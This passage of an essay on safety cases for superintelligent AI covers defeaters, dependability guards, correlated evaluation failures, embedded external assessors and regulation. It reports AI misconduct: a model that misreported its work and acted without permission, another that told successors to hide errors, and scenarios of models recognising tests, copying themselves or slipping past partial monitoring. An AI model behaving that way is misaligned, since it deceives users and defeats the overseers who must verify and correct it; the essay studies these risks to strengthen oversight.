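The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. In the earlier example of a test that aligned systems always pass, a pass scores 0.82 if misaligned systems pass 10 per cent of the time, but only 0.03 if they recognise the test and pass 95 per cent of the time. If aligned systems also misunderstand the test and pass just 60 per cent of the time, the score is −0.23. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to exact numbers, but even to make a rough judgement, whoever writes the case has to consider how a bad system would have performed.

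A *defeater* is a reason to reject part of a case. Some defeaters show that the evidence is too weak or irrelevant, and others are evidence that the claim is false. Whoever writes the case should look for both, and may also write a rival case that the system is unsafe. They can stop when they have dealt with every doubt they know about and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They may leave small doubts unresolved if they have examined and accepted them.

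This gives a validator a stopping point, which "maximally validated" doesn't. But people can only address doubts that somebody has thought of, and a superintelligence might be able to do things that nobody has thought of.

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four ways to argue that an AI won't cause a catastrophe: it may be incapable of causing one, outside controls may prevent it from doing so, it may be trustworthy despite being able to do great harm, or credible AI advisers may judge it safe. The first argument can't work for a superintelligence with real power, and the fourth requires a separate case for trusting the advisers.

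In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby considered it infeasible to understand modern AI almost completely, as engineers traditionally try to do with a critical component. They favoured a "dependability" approach, in which engineers trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems they can understand, like the few lines of code that corrected the water tower's pump. The main difficulty is that a guard often needs AI itself. A driverless car's emergency brake can't protect a cyclist it doesn't recognise. A guard for a superintelligence would have to recognise harmful plans that the guard's designers might not understand.

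### From the specification to daily use

A full case for deploying a superintelligence would have to establish at least that the specification is right, that the system meets it, that the system will keep meeting it in use and after updates, that the system hasn't shaped the evidence, that the judges are competent, and that they are independent. A reviewer who was 99 per cent sure of each of these six claims might be as little as 94 per cent sure that all of them hold, because the doubts can add up.

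Surveys, public consultations, limited trials and complaints from people affected could all help show that the specification is right, and they work best when it is narrow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Testers can use that definition, and OpenAI adds that its safeguards also cover many lesser harms. But a system could stay below that threshold while people gradually lost control of their own lives. Turner's TTQ would forbid this if it went against people's idealised preferences, but no survey can measure those preferences. A short trial also can't show whether people will still be glad of a superintelligence's decisions in fifty years.

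Proofs, tests and inspection can all support the claim that the system meets its specification, and a test can also refute it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it internally. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when that might be unsafe.

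A few clear failures were enough for OpenAI to make this decision without a complete safety case or a perfect system for comparison. If the model had done as well as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would still have needed a separate reason to think GPT-6 Astra was safe enough.

How well a system behaves in use also depends on the organisation using it. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise inside an AI company, long before a model's release. For example, a misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor. The case would therefore have to cover the company's monitors and procedures. Monitoring 98 per cent of the company's computers would provide very little assurance if the model could find the other 2 per cent.

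OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an approach close to the dependability view. OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. When employees and customers start using a model, it gets more access, and OpenAI relies more on its alignment. A superintelligence that ran hospitals or power grids would need extensive access, so the case for deploying it would depend most heavily on showing that it is aligned, which is the hardest claim to establish.

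One of the UK AI Security Institute's sketches, *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), shows how a safety case might allow for imperfect alignment. It concerns an AI that does research inside a company. The case uses debate as evidence that the AI is honest, but it also has to show that the AI won't become much less honest while it works and that some mistakes in its work are acceptable. The last claim is reasonable for research, because scientists can repeat a bad experiment. It would be much harder to defend for a system that could release an engineered organism or start a war.

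### What an update does to the evidence

In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers have thoroughly checked a method of marking test results, but only on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed a little, those checks provide no evidence about the parts that changed.

AI developers often have to decide how much they can infer about a new model from an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the company had rated the earlier Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Inferring Opus 5's risk from Fable 5's is sensible if the tests would have revealed any dangerous difference between the two. But GPT-6.1 Astra was worse aligned than its predecessor, so developers can't assume that a new version is at least as safe as the last.

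A case can also weaken when the system hasn't changed. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic referred to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A safety case therefore needs a rule for what to do when new evidence undermines it. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines include such a rule, under which the company should have a plan ready to immediately pause every training run that the problem affects.

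Updates are a greater problem when AI systems help make them. A developer may use one model to write training examples for the next, or to mark its answers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model, so that they can undo the effects. This is practical with ten models and good records. But a superintelligence that redesigned itself every hour would produce 8,760 versions a year. People couldn't examine them all, so they would need a lasting guarantee, which nobody yet knows how to provide.

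### When the system can shape the evidence

A system may influence what its successors reveal as well as how they behave. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Developers can protect some of the evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of OpenAI's suggestions, including storing records of agents' activity so that nobody can alter them. Automated graders also shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, since rewarding it might teach the model to disguise its intentions. But secure storage can't correct a record that was misleading from the start.

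The analysis can also mislead people. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, found that the AI agents analysing the records often produced work that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details. As far as anyone knows, those mistakes were unintentional. If agents of the same kind as the system under investigation had a reason to protect it, their mistakes might have been much harder to notice.

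This matters because it can affect several kinds of evidence at once. Suppose a company tests a system, inspects its internals and has other AIs review its work. Each method has a 10 per cent chance of approving an unsafe system. If they fail independently, the chance that all three approve it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose all three methods assume that the system can't tell when people are checking it. There is a 5 per cent chance that this is false, in which case all three will approve the unsafe system. The chance that they all fail becomes

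0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1 per cent, which is roughly 51 times higher. Adding more evidence of the same kind hardly helps:

| Evidence | Chance that every method approves an unsafe system |
|---|---|
| Three methods, no shared assumption | 0.1% |
| Three methods, 5% chance of a shared false assumption | 5.1% |
| Four methods, 5% chance of a shared false assumption | 5.0% |
| Three methods, 1% chance of a shared false assumption | 1.1% |

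The company would gain far more by checking the assumption than by adding a fourth method.

Measuring each method's errors separately wouldn't reveal the problem. Across all cases, including those where the assumption is false, each method would approve 14.5 per cent of unsafe systems. Multiplying the three methods' rates together would give 0.3 per cent, which is still about 17 times too low.

These figures apply to an unsafe system. If an inspector initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the system was unsafe, and safe systems always passed, three approvals would reduce that chance to about 1 in 9,000 without the shared assumption and about 1 in 178 with it. Many people would accept a 1 in 178 risk with a new household appliance, but it is far too high when everyone's future is at stake.

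Some evidence doesn't depend on this assumption. For example, a proof about the code that limits a pump is valid whether or not the AI knows that people are watching. But such a proof covers only what the code controls. Nearly all the evidence about a superintelligence's aims would come from watching it, questioning it or reading its internals, so most of that evidence could be unreliable at once if the assumption is false.

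### What developers now have to show

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than planes or nuclear plants. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later use.

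Under the guidelines, a colleague outside the team that wrote the case looks for its weaknesses and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The dissenting report puts Bloomfield and Rushby's search for defeaters into practice. The separate vetoes help because one worried person can prevent a mistake. But all three reviewers work for the same company and will probably read the same evidence, so their approvals are not very independent.

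thezvi considers the guidelines a great improvement but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One worry is that they rely on listing the possible risks. This is the gap that Bloomfield and Rushby's extra claim would expose.

### Outside judges

Outside reviewers have less incentive than a company's own staff to approve its models, but they can judge only what the company lets them see. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

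Apollo Research's part looks most like a safety case. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine people's control over them or their successors. The team will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage such attempts, that tough tests can't provoke them, that none happened when employees used the models, and that people could detect the reasoning behind them.

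The others have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

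Assessors also have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI to have substantive conversations with employees the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

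OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the omissions affect its conclusions. This is much better than a secret restriction because readers know when to be less confident, although they still can't know what the missing evidence would have shown.

Assessors need to be competent as well as independent. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, emphasises the company's control over the assessors. It also reports that Greenblatt admits researchers lack good ways to understand what large groups of AI agents are doing. Complete access wouldn't solve that problem. To assess a superintelligence, they would need a way to judge work beyond their own ability, and evidence that their method would still work on a system cleverer than any they had tried it on.

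Assessors' findings also have to affect the decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers give the results little weight. An assessor who can stop a release has much more influence than one who can only publish a warning, but no outsider holds any of OpenAI's three vetoes.

### Who decides what is safe enough

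Even with perfect evidence, people would still have to decide how much risk to accept. If a system had a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe and was likely to cure several cancers, some people would want it deployed immediately and others would prefer to wait. Developers now largely make this choice themselves. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks before the company releases its more dangerous models, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

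On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of industry-wide capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each one. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI also warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, so alignment alone would not be enough for approval.

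Companies would still play a large part in writing the rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Developers know a lot about their own systems, so excluding them would be foolish. But each has a reason to prefer a standard that its next model can meet.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would take the decision away from developers. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably. It doesn't specify how many scientists have to agree or how to measure public support.

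A scientific consensus would be evidence that the system was safe, although even a thousand scientists would be wrong if they all relied on the same misleading test. Public support is weaker evidence of safety, because most people can't assess a proof or an audit, but it matters when choosing the specification and deciding how much risk to accept. People might reasonably reject even a safe superintelligence because they don't want a machine to make so many of their decisions.

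A law can give auditors a much narrower job. A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could then have used the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Each organisation would have proposed its own plan for keeping risks acceptable, so its auditors would have had to establish that a developer met the standards of care in that plan. They wouldn't have had to show that a model was aligned with humanity, or even as safe as possible.

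A 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required people who carried out AI audits under state law to register with a state agency, and would have let the public report them for misconduct. These measures might help a company avoid a dishonest auditor, but the bill didn't define a safe AI.

The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026, also concentrates on what companies do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Suppose a company promises to run 40 tests, keep the results and have three executives review them. An auditor can confirm that it did so by checking the records and interviewing the executives. To certify the kind of gold-standard AGI Turner imagines, the auditor would also have to establish that those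 were the right 40 tests, and that a system able to recognise each of them as a test had passed for the right reasons.
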